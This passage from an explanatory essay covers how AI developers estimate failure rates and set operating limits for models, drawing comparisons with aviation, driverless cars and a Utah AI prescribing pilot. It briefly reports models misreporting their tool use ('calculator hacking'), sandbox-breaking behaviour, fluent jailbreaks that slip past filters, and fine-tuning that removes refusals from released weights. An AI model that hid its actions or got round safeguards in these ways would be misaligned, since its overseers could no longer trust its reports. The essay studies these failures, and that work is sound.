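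The estimate's biggest limitation is its assumption that future failures come from the same source as past ones. An ecologist who has counted the animals in a forest can estimate how many species remain to be found there, but that estimate is useless for the marsh next door. If the agent's first customers build websites and a bank then starts using it on 40-year-old accounting software, the 400 recorded failures are a poor guide to the bank's. The same is true if the company adds a tool to the scaffold or the developer replaces the weights. Even when nothing changes, attackers violate the formula's assumption that failures turn up at random, because they deliberately search for rare ones.

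A company can at least notice when the estimate no longer holds. If the estimate is 6%, the company should expect about three new types in the next 50 failures. If it finds 15, the source of the failures has almost certainly changed, and it should start counting again.

### What company frameworks promise

A company can only keep such a count if it looks for new kinds of harm after release and has a procedure for adding them to its analysis. Few large AI developers had committed to this by late 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve companies from 0% to 100% on each of 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most of the researchers work at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for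 Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

Scores were especially low on finding and adding new risks:

| What the policy should contain | Highest score | Companies scoring 10% or less |
|---|---|---|
| A process for finding unknown risks before release | 10% | 12 of 12 |
| A process for spotting new areas of risk after release | 50% (Meta and Cohere) | 9 of 12 |
| A way to add newly found risks to the company's risk models | 75% (Meta) | 10 of 12 |

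Most of the companies tracked two to four areas of risk, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and few explained why they had left others out. Cohere said it excluded models that act or copy themselves without human control because the research on whether such abilities would arise and cause harm was too immature.

Meta came closest to a procedure for keeping the list open. In its policy, it described periodic threat-modelling exercises with experts, allowed for "entirely new risk domains", and promised new tests for any new threats the exercises identified. However, the process for adding risks began only when a model could carry out a whole threat scenario. Stelling and colleagues point out that this could miss harmful abilities that fall short of a whole scenario.

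These scores measure companies' written promises, and a company may do more or less in practice than its policy requires. The scoring also involves judgement, and SaferAI had helped write the policy of one of the companies, G42. Some policies have changed since, including Anthropic's, which was replaced in February 2026.

OpenAI once made a stricter promise. In an early version of its framework, it set up a dedicated team effort to identify and add new categories of risk, and admitted that the existing categories were "almost certainly not exhaustive". The version that Stelling and colleagues scored did not include this commitment.

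## Failure rates for systems with random outputs

Once a company has listed a hazard, it needs to estimate how often that hazard is likely to cause harm. The randomness of an AI model's answers does not rule out such an estimate, because engineers have for decades given failure rates to valves and circuit breakers, which also fail at unpredictable times.

### What a failure rate needs

Even a program that always gives the same output for the same input has a failure rate, because nobody knows which inputs people will give it next. Suppose that P(x) is the probability that the next input is *x*, and that F(x) is 1 if the program fails on *x* and 0 if it doesn't. The chance that the next input causes a failure is

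p = Σ P(x) · F(x)

Engineers use this formula for software that has to act on demand, such as a plant's automatic shutdown. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) argues that the same ideas apply to AI models. A model may fail on some attempts at *x* and succeed on others, so F(x) can be any probability between 0 and 1, but the sum works the same way. An agent that always fails on the same 0.1% of requests has the same failure rate as one that fails 0.1% of the time on every request, but only the second agent's customers can fix a mistake by trying again.

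To use the formula, an assessor has to define a failure, keep the system fixed and know how people use it.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) predicts how many failures will occur by multiplying a model's failure rate by its expected number of queries. The prediction can change a great deal depending on whether failures include only harmful answers, any answer to a request the model should have refused, or gibberish as well. It also depends on who or what judges the answers, because human reviewers disagree with each other, and AI models that grade answers tend to favour long ones and their own.

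The fixed system has to include everything between the request and the result, because the software around a model can change the failure rate. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) describes a test in which AI models translated written descriptions into SysML, a language that engineers use to model systems. Only 309 of 604 first attempts followed the language's rules. When software checked each attempt and had the model correct it, all 604 eventually followed them.

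The failure rate depends just as much on the pattern of use, which reliability engineers call the operational profile. Zhao cites results in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. If 90% of a customer's questions resemble the easier set and the rest resemble the harder set, the model will get about 13% of them wrong. If only 10% resemble the easier set, it will get about 41% wrong. In one experiment, changing only the layout of the prompts also shifted a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points.

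Zhao gives an example of a claim that covers all this, for an assistant that handles billing disputes. The claim specifies the group of customers, the version of the service and a period of validity. Failures are counted per conversation, and a failure is anything at least as serious as materially wrong advice. The developer must be 95% confident that fewer than 2.5% of conversations fail. The 2.5% is illustrative. Very few published test results include this much detail.

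### What a clean test can show

Suppose that a developer draws *n* prompts at random from real use and the model handles all of them without a failure. If the true failure rate is *p* and the prompts are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)^n. The usual practice is to rule out any rate that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. The rates that remain satisfy

(1 − p)^n ≥ 0.05, or p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

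The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large *n* the right-hand side is close to 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For the 604 successful translations, it gives an upper bound of about 0.5% on the failure rate, at least for similar prompts and the same models.

If the developer of the coding agent's model runs 3,000 prompts without a failure, it can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%. A model that fails 0.1% of the time would still have a 5% chance of passing this test, and if the agent makes 10 million calls a day, it would fail 10,000 times a day. The true rate may be much lower, but the developer would need 30 million prompts without a failure to show that the agent fails no more than once a day on average. A single failure in n prompts raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the developer would then need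 about 4,700 prompts to support the claim of 0.1%.

Similar tests provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. A model that misunderstands a customer early in a conversation will often repeat the mistake in later answers. If each conversation contributes *m* answers and the correlation between them is *ρ*, the effective number of tests is roughly the total divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 300 conversations of ten answers each and a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 tests are equivalent to about 545 independent ones, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.1% to about 0.55%.

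Developers also choose many of their test prompts because they expect them to cause failures. This helps them find faults, but the share of those prompts that fail is not the failure rate customers will see. The number of faults fixed is an even worse guide to that rate. In the 1980s, the IBM researcher Edward Adams found that about a third of the known faults in nine of the company's products each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. Zhao calculates that fixing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while fixing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2. A developer that has fixed 40 hazards in its agent may therefore have made it much safer or hardly safer, depending on how often those hazards caused failures.

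### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation regulators ask for failure rates far lower than anyone could demonstrate with a few thousand tests. Each safety-critical system on a US airliner should fail less than once in a billion flight-hours. Downer (2017), in *The Aviation Paradox*, points out that to demonstrate this, a test system would have to run for more than 114,000 years without a failure. By the rule of three, 95% confidence would take three times as long, or more than 300 years with a thousand systems running at once.

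In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli at NASA, and separately Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini in London, argued that testing therefore cannot establish such low rates for software. A short calculation shows how little a clean record proves by itself. Suppose an assessor starts out with no idea of the failure rate and treats every rate as equally likely. After *t* hours without a failure, the chance of getting through another *x* hours is

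t / (t + x)

A program that has run for a year without failing has only an even chance of running for another year without failing. To be 99.9999999% sure that it will get through the next hour, an assessor would need a record of a billion hours without a failure. Anyone who makes a stronger claim than the record supports must rely partly on other evidence.

Engineers often supply that evidence with redundancy, which means installing more parts than the system needs. Downer (2009) explains in *When Failure is an Option* that if a part fails once in 10,000 flights, two such parts will both fail on the same flight only once in 100 million, provided their failures are independent. Laboratory tests then have to establish only the rate of one failure in 10,000 flights.

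Parts often fail together for the same reason. In 1982 volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a Boeing 747 over the Indian Ocean, although the crew restarted them. In 1996 the guidance computer on Europe's Ariane 5 rocket shut down because its software produced a number too large for it to handle. The backup computer ran the same software and shut down as well, and the rocket broke apart 39 seconds into its first flight.

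AI developers can try something similar by running a model several times and taking the majority answer. Kim, Gu and colleagues tried this in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), using simple maths problems with varied names and numbers. Voting removed many of the random errors, but not the mistakes a model made nearly every time. In one set of problems, about 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, involved the fraction 2/7. Multiplying the runs' failure rates together as if the runs were independent would have given a much lower figure than the true one. Using one copy of a model to check another's work has the same weakness, because both have the same weights.

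### Why airliners are as reliable as regulators predict

Downer finds the success of aviation puzzling. Regulators cannot use tests to establish that an airliner will meet their standard, and their redundancy calculations rest on doubtful assumptions. Yet airliners fly so many hours that people can eventually check the predictions against experience, and the predictions have usually been right.

According to Downer, regulators rely much less on tests than their paperwork suggests. They look at how earlier aircraft have performed, judge that the changes in the new one won't make it worse, and assume that it will be about as reliable. This works because manufacturers change their designs very slowly. For example, they put electronic flight controls into airliners only after the military had used them for decades, even though the controls save weight and therefore fuel. Slow change also means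 that the lessons of old accidents still apply.

Downer offers Concorde as an example of what happens without this continuity. The supersonic airliner was new in almost every respect. Only 14 entered service, and they made about 50,000 flights before one crashed near Paris in 2000, a much worse record than ordinary airliners have. This suggests that Concorde was less safe, but one accident in 50,000 flights is compatible with true rates from about one in 10,000 to one in a million. Downer notes a similar problem with reactors, which are too few and too varied in design for experience to confirm the predicted rates.

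Operating experience accumulates much faster for an AI model than for an aircraft. At 10 million calls a day, the coding agent would make three billion calls in 300 days. If someone could check every call and found no failures, that would be enough to claim a failure rate below one in a billion. But aircraft designs change slowly, so experience with older designs remains useful, whereas a new AI model may differ from its predecessor in any of its abilities.

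### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

Researchers have looked for ways to estimate the rates of rare failures without waiting for them to happen. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Anthropic, used the fact that a model has some probability of misbehaving on a prompt even if it behaves well when somebody tries it. They could estimate this "elicitation probability" by running a prompt many times or by calculating how likely the model was to write a particular harmful sentence.

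Most of the risk usually comes from a few prompts with unusually high probabilities, and a larger number of prompts will contain worse ones. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in *n* exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that, for large *n*, it roughly follows

−log Q(n) = C · n^(−k)

where *C* and *k* are constants. They fitted these constants to the ten worst prompts in a small test and used the result to predict the worst prompt in a much larger set.

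For example, suppose that the worst prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000, or 10^−4, and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 10^−3. The exponent has shrunk from −4 to −3, three-quarters of its previous size. The formula implies that it will shrink by the same proportion each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, to −2.25 and then to about −1.69. A developer who had never seen the model misbehave could therefore forecast that the worst prompt in 10,000 would succeed about 0.6% of the time, and the worst in 100,000 about 2% of the time.

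Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for help in making dangerous substances. They used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of test sizes, 72% of their forecasts for the worst prompt were that close. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

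Even a forecast with a tenfold error is useful to a developer whose test found no failures. The bigger weakness is that another AI model wrote both the test prompts and the simulated "deployment" prompts in the same way. Real attackers change their methods when something doesn't work, which Jones and colleagues did not study. They also never forecast for more than about a thousand times as many prompts as they had tested.

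Testing only a small number of prompts can be misleading if each prompt has a tiny chance of producing a harmful answer. If a million prompts each independently have a one-in-a-million chance, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 63%.

Kim and colleagues calculate that directly measuring a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, with a standard error of a tenth of that rate, would take about 10 million runs. They reduced the number of runs needed by up to 156 times by learning which inputs caused failures, testing those inputs more often, and correcting the estimate for the oversampling. Among models that were more than 99.9% accurate, failure rates differed by up to a factor of 2.4.

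*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) applied the same principle to a model's answers. The researchers altered the model's internal signals so that it gave harmful answers more often, then collected answers from the altered model. If the altered model was a thousand times more likely than the original to write a given harmful answer, they counted that answer as a thousandth of a failure. Their estimates matched those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

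The experiments also showed that testing each request only once can miss many harmful answers. Angell and colleagues gave Meta's Llama-3.1-8B 313 harmful requests. Its most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of them, but after 10,000 attempts at each request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74%. Rewording a request could matter even more. One request about spreading xenophobia had about a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4, but the worst of 25 rewordings had a 19% chance.

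This method requires access to the model's weights, and the researchers tested it only on fairly small models and single replies. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples from the unaltered model and devotes more computing to partly written answers that seem to be heading towards the rare event.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that outsiders can use when they can see only a model's answers. It needed as few as 200 tests and estimated, for instance, how often a model would produce an extremely long reply. However, the study used mathematically generated prompts, and it warns that the resulting probabilities do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use. The method is suitable for comparing models,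 but a company that wants to know how many failures its customers will see still needs data on what those customers ask.

### Replaying real conversations

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used OpenAI's data to forecast how a model would behave after release. They took ChatGPT conversations with an existing model, removed its last answer, and had an unreleased model answer instead. An AI grader then looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about the use of a tool. After the release, they checked their forecasts by grading real conversations in the same way. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series.

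According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), forecasts of misbehaviour rates were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 7. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual test on difficult prompts.

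For GPT-5.4, though, the predictions by Williams and colleagues were hardly better overall than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one. They were closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Rates had changed substantially for 11 of the 20 kinds, and the predictions were closer for 8 of those.

Their largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, and the true figure was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. They traced most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the live service. They estimate that with a perfect replica of the service, their worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been off by a factor of about 2.5.

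The study would not have covered the hypothetical coding agent, because it left out conversations that came through the interface other companies use to buy access. In a separate experiment, the researchers replayed about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems would have been dangerous, so another model simulated the tools by making up plausible results. When that model had copies of the code and records of past results, an AI judge could not tell the simulated sessions from real ones. The agent's builder might be able to run similar simulations with its own records.

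Replaying conversations cannot reveal the rarest failures. OpenAI puts the detection limit in its experiments at about 1 in 200,000 messages. At 10 million calls a day, a failure slightly rarer than that could still occur nearly 50 times a day.

### Driverless cars

The best-measured failure rates for a system that learned its behaviour from data probably come from driverless cars. Crashes are easier to recognise than bad answers, and companies such as Waymo run their own cars, so they can count every mile. They can also compare their results with those of human drivers.

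In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. The US road death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

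*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) noted that Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles by 2020. For most of those miles, a person was ready to take over. In 2025 Waymo passed 100 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Even if nobody had died in a crash in those miles, the upper bound on its death rate would have been about 3 per 100 million miles, nearly three times the human rate. Injury crashes are far more common, so comparing them takes fewer miles. Waymo's researchers have reported substantially fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers have in the same cities. The comparison is the company's own, and it depends on how many minor crashes human drivers never report, but it is much better evidence than anyone has for a general-purpose AI model.

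Waymo also updates its software as the miles accumulate, so its totals combine many versions. They are a fair guide to the current version only if the updates have not made the driving worse. A cautious company can limit this risk by expanding gradually, with each stretch of safe driving supporting a modest expansion. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) calls this "confidence bootstrapping". Under the earlier assumption that every failure rate is equally likely at the start, a fleet with a million crash-free miles has a 91% chance of driving another 100,000 miles without a crash. An AI developer could release a new model to more and more customers in the same way, but the record would support each step only if the model stayed the same.

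### Carrying evidence to a new version

Updating an AI service's weights may change the chance of failure on any input, and new customers change how often each input arrives. A new scaffold can do both, so tests in which the chat assistant never failed put no limit on the coding agent's failure rate. A new grader changes the measured failure rate even if the service stays the same, so Zhao recommends recording the grader's version as well.

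Newer models are often more capable, but they can also misbehave more. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and OpenAI found in tests before release that GPT-5.5 was more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories when staff used it for coding.

Discarding all the old evidence after every small update would also be wasteful. Bayesian statistics lets an assessor keep some of it by combining earlier beliefs with new test results. Ordinarily, the assessor must first say how likely every possible failure rate is, which few people can do honestly. Conservative Bayesian methods require only a few statements that the assessor can defend. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains that these methods consider every set of beliefs consistent with those statements and use the one that gives the least favourable result.

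Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, developed such a method for programs that replace older ones. A simplified calculation shows the idea. Suppose the old version of an agent handled 30,000 representative tasks without a failure, which gives 95% confidence that its failure rate was at most 0.01%. Suppose also that its developer, knowing this record, is 90% sure that the new version is no worse. There is a 5% chance that the first belief is wrong and a 10% chance that the second is. If these chances don't overlap, the developer can still be 85% sure that the new version's rate is at most 0.01%. (This treats the 95% confidence as a probability, which is itself a simplification.)

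The developer wants to be 95% sure that the new rate is at most 0.1%. The least favourable beliefs that fit its statements are an 85% chance that the rate is exactly 0.01% and a 15% chance that it is just above 0.1%. After *n* clean tests of the new version, its confidence is

0.85 × 0.9999^n / (0.85 × 0.9999^n + 0.15 × 0.999^n)

This reaches 95% after about 1,350 tests, while the developer would need 3,000 if it ignored the old version. But if the developer is only 55% sure that the new version is no worse, the 85% in the formula drops to 50%. It would then need about 3,270 tests, so the old record would not help.

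Conservative methods can also deal with some of the other problems. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) derives cautious bounds for tests that may be related, and *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) calculates the worst-case chance that software will keep running without a failure. But no formula can supply the 90%. An engineer who changes one line of the agent's scaffold may be able to show exactly what the change affects, but a developer that replaces the weights has to test the new model to find out whether it is worse. The developer can't then count those tests again as evidence of a low failure rate.

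## Operating limits for models

A measured failure rate holds only for the conditions under which it was measured. Engineers therefore often work out the range of conditions in which a system is safe, called its operating envelope, and build equipment to keep the system inside it.

### A measured variable, a limit, a monitor and a response

An envelope needs a variable that instruments can measure, a limit on that variable, a monitor that compares the two, and a response that starts when the system reaches the limit. In an airliner, one such variable is the load factor, the lift on the wings divided by the aircraft's weight. It is 1 in level flight and rises when the pilot pulls up or turns steeply. Large airliners must withstand a load factor of at least 2.5. On an Airbus A320 with its flaps in, sensors measure the load factor and the flight computers keep it from exceeding 2.5, even if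 the pilot pulls the stick all the way back.

An aircraft also has a lower limit on its speed, below which the wings stall, or suddenly lose lift. The two limits are connected, because the stall speed rises with the square root of the load factor *n*:

V(n) = V(1) × √n

An aircraft that stalls at 120 knots in level flight will stall at about 190 knots at a load factor of 2.5. Engineers draw the limits on speed and load factor on a single chart, and test pilots fly to its edges. They don't have to test every point inside, because air and metal usually respond smoothly, so a point between two safe ones is normally safe too.

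The protection also depends on the monitor working. In 2009, ice crystals blocked the airspeed probes of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic. The readings became unreliable, and the computers switched to a mode without stall protection. The crew stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died.

Makers of automated driving systems use a broader version of the idea, the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work, such as roads, weather, time of day and traffic. When California approved Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot in 2023, the system could drive only on certain highways, in daylight, at up to 40 miles per hour. When these conditions end, the car signals the driver to take over, and if the driver doesn't respond within about 10 seconds, it brakes to a stop.

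A car can check most of that domain with a map, a clock and a speedometer. Other conditions are harder to check. Drive Pilot could not operate in construction zones, and a car has to recognise those from camera images, using software that learned from examples and can be wrong. Stopping isn't always a safe response, either. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, some of Waymo's driverless cars stopped at junctions where the traffic lights had failed and held up traffic.

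### Why a range of inputs does not work

A developer could claim that a model is safe for prompts like those it has tested and refuse the rest, but "like" is hard to define for text. "Delete the test database" and "delete the live database" differ by one word, but only the second would be a disaster. The developer can cap a prompt's length, but there are about 10^100 possible prompts of 20 tokens if the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. A pump that works at 100 and 200 gallons per minute will probably work at 150, but a developer can't infer a model's safety this way because prompts don't lie along a scale.

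Researchers have built tests for unfamiliar input, which might stand in for a range. One simple measure is perplexity, which shows how surprising a text is to a language model:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log p(i))

Here *n* is the number of tokens and *p(i)* is the probability the model gave to token *i* before seeing it. If every token had a probability of 10%, the perplexity would be 10. Other tests measure how much the network's internal signals differ from those that ordinary text produces.

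These tests have some use. Early automated jailbreaks often ended in gibberish, which has a very high perplexity, so a filter could catch them. Attackers then found jailbreaks written in fluent prose. The larger problem is that unfamiliarity is a poor guide to danger. A folder of code with comments in Icelandic would be unfamiliar to the coding agent's model but harmless. "Clear out the old customer records" is ordinary English, but it could ruin a customer whose agent has access to the live database.

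### Limits on what the agent can reach

The company that built the coding agent can set limits on other variables, because ordinary software can measure them. It might choose these:

| Variable | Limit | Monitor | Response at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | businesses with a verified account | login system | refuse the session |
| Tools | read files, edit files, run tests | scaffold's list of commands | do not run the command |
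| Permissions | a copy of the code, no passwords for live servers | operating system | deny the request |
| Run time | two hours per task | clock | stop and save the work |
| Spending | $50 per customer per day | token counter | stop and ask the customer |

None of these limits requires anyone to understand the model. The clock and the operating system work the same way whatever the model outputs, even if an attacker takes control of the model through a hidden instruction. The company can base the numbers on its testing. If its testers never let the agent run for longer than two hours, two hours is a sensible limit, because the company has no evidence about how the agent behaves after that.

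Spending limits also restrict what a customer can get the model to do by trying repeatedly. Suppose an attack succeeds 2% of the time, each try costs $0.50, and the attacker can tell when one has worked. With $50, the attacker can afford 100 tries and has an 87% chance of at least one success. A $5 limit allows 10 tries and cuts the chance to 18%. The company has to apply the limit to each customer and make it hard to open several accounts, or the attacker will start again with a new one.

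A dollar limit also loosens when prices fall. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for a model released in November 2026, lists $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, 20% less than the previous version. The same $50 would now buy 25% more tokens, and the attacker's chance of success would rise from 87% to 92% even if the new model were no better at the attack. A token limit would avoid this, though a better model would still do more with each token.

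No single party controls the whole envelope. The developer of the model can decide who has access and how much they use, but the second company chooses the tools, and the customer decides which passwords to leave in the files. Stopping an agent when it reaches a limit also needs care. If a time limit stops the agent halfway through changing a database's format, the data may be in a worse state than before, much as a driverless car can cause trouble by stopping at a junction.

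### One model under two sets of limits

Anthropic sells one model under two names with different limits. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes them as "the same underlying model". Anyone can buy Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that do security or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through two verification programmes.

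For most customers, then, the limit is on the subject of the request. The monitor is a set of classifiers, programs trained to sort text into categories. Anthropic ran them on every request to Fable 5 and 5.1, and Fable 5.2 works similarly. If a classifier flags a request, a weaker model answers instead. In most of Anthropic's own products this happens automatically, with Opus 4.8 answering on cybersecurity and Opus 5 on biology. Companies that buy access for their own software have to set up the fallback themselves. Anthropic also keeps Fable conversations for 30 days by default to look for misuse.

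*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the classifiers block most biology research and security work such as writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw). Enterprise customers outside the cybersecurity programme can use Mythos through Claude Security, a product that scans their code for flaws and tracks the repairs. For this access, Anthropic limits what customers can do with the model instead of checking their credentials.

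The classifiers leave most of Fable's abilities unaffected. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos scored 75.3%. Anthropic reports hacking results only for Mythos, which rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published security flaws. Anyone who got around the classifiers would therefore have a very capable hacking tool.

Operating limits can change over time. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring subjects such as virology. In early tests, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, with about 60% fewer blocks in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before.

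A classifier can block far fewer requests without missing more dangerous ones, because nearly all the blocked requests may have been harmless. Suppose that 100 requests in a million are dangerous, and that a classifier catches 99% of these but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. It will block 99 dangerous requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. A better classifier could halve the number of blocks and catch just as many dangerous requests. Raising the score at which the existing classifier blocks a request could also halve the number, but would let more dangerous requests through. The 55% fall in blocked requests fits either explanation, so an outsider would need to know how many dangerous requests each version misses to tell which is right.

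*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully test Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On the ProgramBench benchmark, the fallback rate was 100%. Some testers also held back their private test questions because Anthropic would have stored them.

### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Much tighter limits took effect in Utah in October 2026, when the state let an AI system from Nolla Health issue initial prescriptions for acne (Bruce 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The pilot runs for a year.

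*Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes the limits on a system that prescribes acne treatments. The system treats only adults and doesn't treat severe acne. It can choose only from a pre-approved set of topical treatments. For the first 100 patients, a doctor must approve every prescription before the patient gets it. For the next 500, the system issues prescriptions itself and a doctor reviews them daily. After that, doctors review a weekly sample.

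The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) gives Nolla relief from state rules "solely as outlined in the Proposal", the company's own description of the service. Nolla may not use that relief to offer anything else, and all the parties must approve any change to the proposal in writing. This is close to a design basis, because the text is fixed and there is a procedure for changing it. The agreement is explicitly not a state endorsement of the technology, and it does not affect federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, has asked whether the system counts as a medical device that needs federal review.

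The drug list does the most for safety. The strongest treatment on it limits how much harm a prescription can do, just as the largest pipe in a reactor limits how big a break can be. An earlier Utah pilot, in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions, is similarly limited to a list of 192 medicines, according to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*. The state's medical board still wanted the pilot suspended. In *Medical Board Doctronic Response (2026)*, the Utah Department of Commerce replied that a doctor was still reviewing every refill, and that each agreement is a "controlled test" of one way of delivering a service.

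Suppose the reviewers find no bad prescriptions among the 500 patients. By the rule of three, Nolla could then be 95% confident that fewer than 0.6% of similar patients would get one. That is useful evidence about common errors, but there could still be up to 120 bad prescriptions among 20,000 patients, and a harm that affects one patient in 5,000 would have only about a 10% chance of appearing among the 500.

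The figure is also weaker for any smaller group. If 25 of the 500 patients had very dark skin, on which redness is harder to see in a photograph, a clean record would show only that the failure rate for these patients was below about 11%. A doctor who reviews the prescription the same day won't see a reaction that starts three weeks later. The drug list doesn't help with omissions, such as missing a suspicious mole that a dermatologist would have noticed during an ordinary visit.

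The state and the company also have to agree on what "clean" means. Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. At a 3% disagreement rate, 500 patients would produce about 15 disagreements, and a run with none would be almost impossible. Many disagreements are harmless, since two dermatologists may well choose different creams, so the pilot needs a stricter definition of failure than disagreement. However good the results are, they would be evidence only about mild acne in adults who signed up for an app, and only while the system stays the same.

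### Can anyone assure a model without a specified use?

Nolla's system has one use, while Fable has as many as its customers can think of. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that safety engineering cannot assure a system with such open-ended uses. They work at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry, and write mainly about military uses of AI.

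Khlaaf and Myers West start by asking how safe is safe enough, which depends on the application. Engineers often express the answer as a safety integrity level. At the strictest level, a protective function may fail between 0.001% and 0.01% of the times it is needed, and at the lowest, between 1% and 10%. A safety case then has to show that a particular system meets the chosen level in a defined environment, by tracing how its faults could cause harm there. Without a chosen application, there is no level to meet and no environment in which to trace the faults. Khlaaf and Myers West conclude that trying to assess "general" safety makes evaluating risk intractable.

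Khlaaf and Myers West draw a comparison with aviation, where regulators approve a particular design against particular requirements and have no standard way to assess a generic vehicle. They argue that a model's score on puzzles or general tasks is similarly weak evidence of how it would perform in choosing military targets. They make the same criticism of red-teaming, because a harmful output is a hazard only in some context. They also object to developers choosing their own thresholds. They argue that societies should decide through democratic deliberation how much risk to accept, and say the US did this for nuclear power.

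People who assess general abilities reply that attackers don't keep to the specified use. A model that can break into servers brings that ability into every product that includes it, and its developer has to make the release decision before most of those products exist. Goemans and colleagues recommend asking the narrower question of what a given actor could elicit, which specifies the attacker, whereas a safety engineer would specify the application.

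Some developers already organise their safety arguments around threats. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues, among other things, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that unknown severe misalignment across all contexts is "very unlikely". Khlaaf and Myers West had criticised earlier claims of this kind for lacking numerical thresholds and leaving words such as "catastrophe" undefined. They made a similar complaint about *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), in which Ibrahim Habli and colleagues tried to make general safety arguments easier to verify.

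Khlaaf and Myers West are right that general tests can't show that the coding agent is safe for a bank. But the tests show how much damage the agent could do if its limits failed, which the bank also needs to know. Aviation offers a partial solution. Regulators approve jet engines separately from aircraft, and the manufacturer must publish the limits within which the engine is safe. Anyone who builds an aircraft around the engine must show that it stays within them. A model's developer could likewise publish the conditions it has tested, and the company that builds an agent could show that the agent stays within them. This would be harder for a model's developer than for an engine maker, because an engine's use is known in advance.

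### Where the limits fail

Envelopes stop working once a developer publishes a model's weights. The login system, classifiers and spending limit are software around the model, and anyone with the weights can run the model without them. They can also fine-tune it to stop refusing harmful requests. Since extra computing can make up for a weaker model, attackers with a published model may not need to get past a private model's limits. The rules that Goemans and colleagues propose for cloud companies would cover part of this gap, because a cloud company can identify its customers and measure how much they use. The rules would not cover a model small enough to run on a single machine at home.

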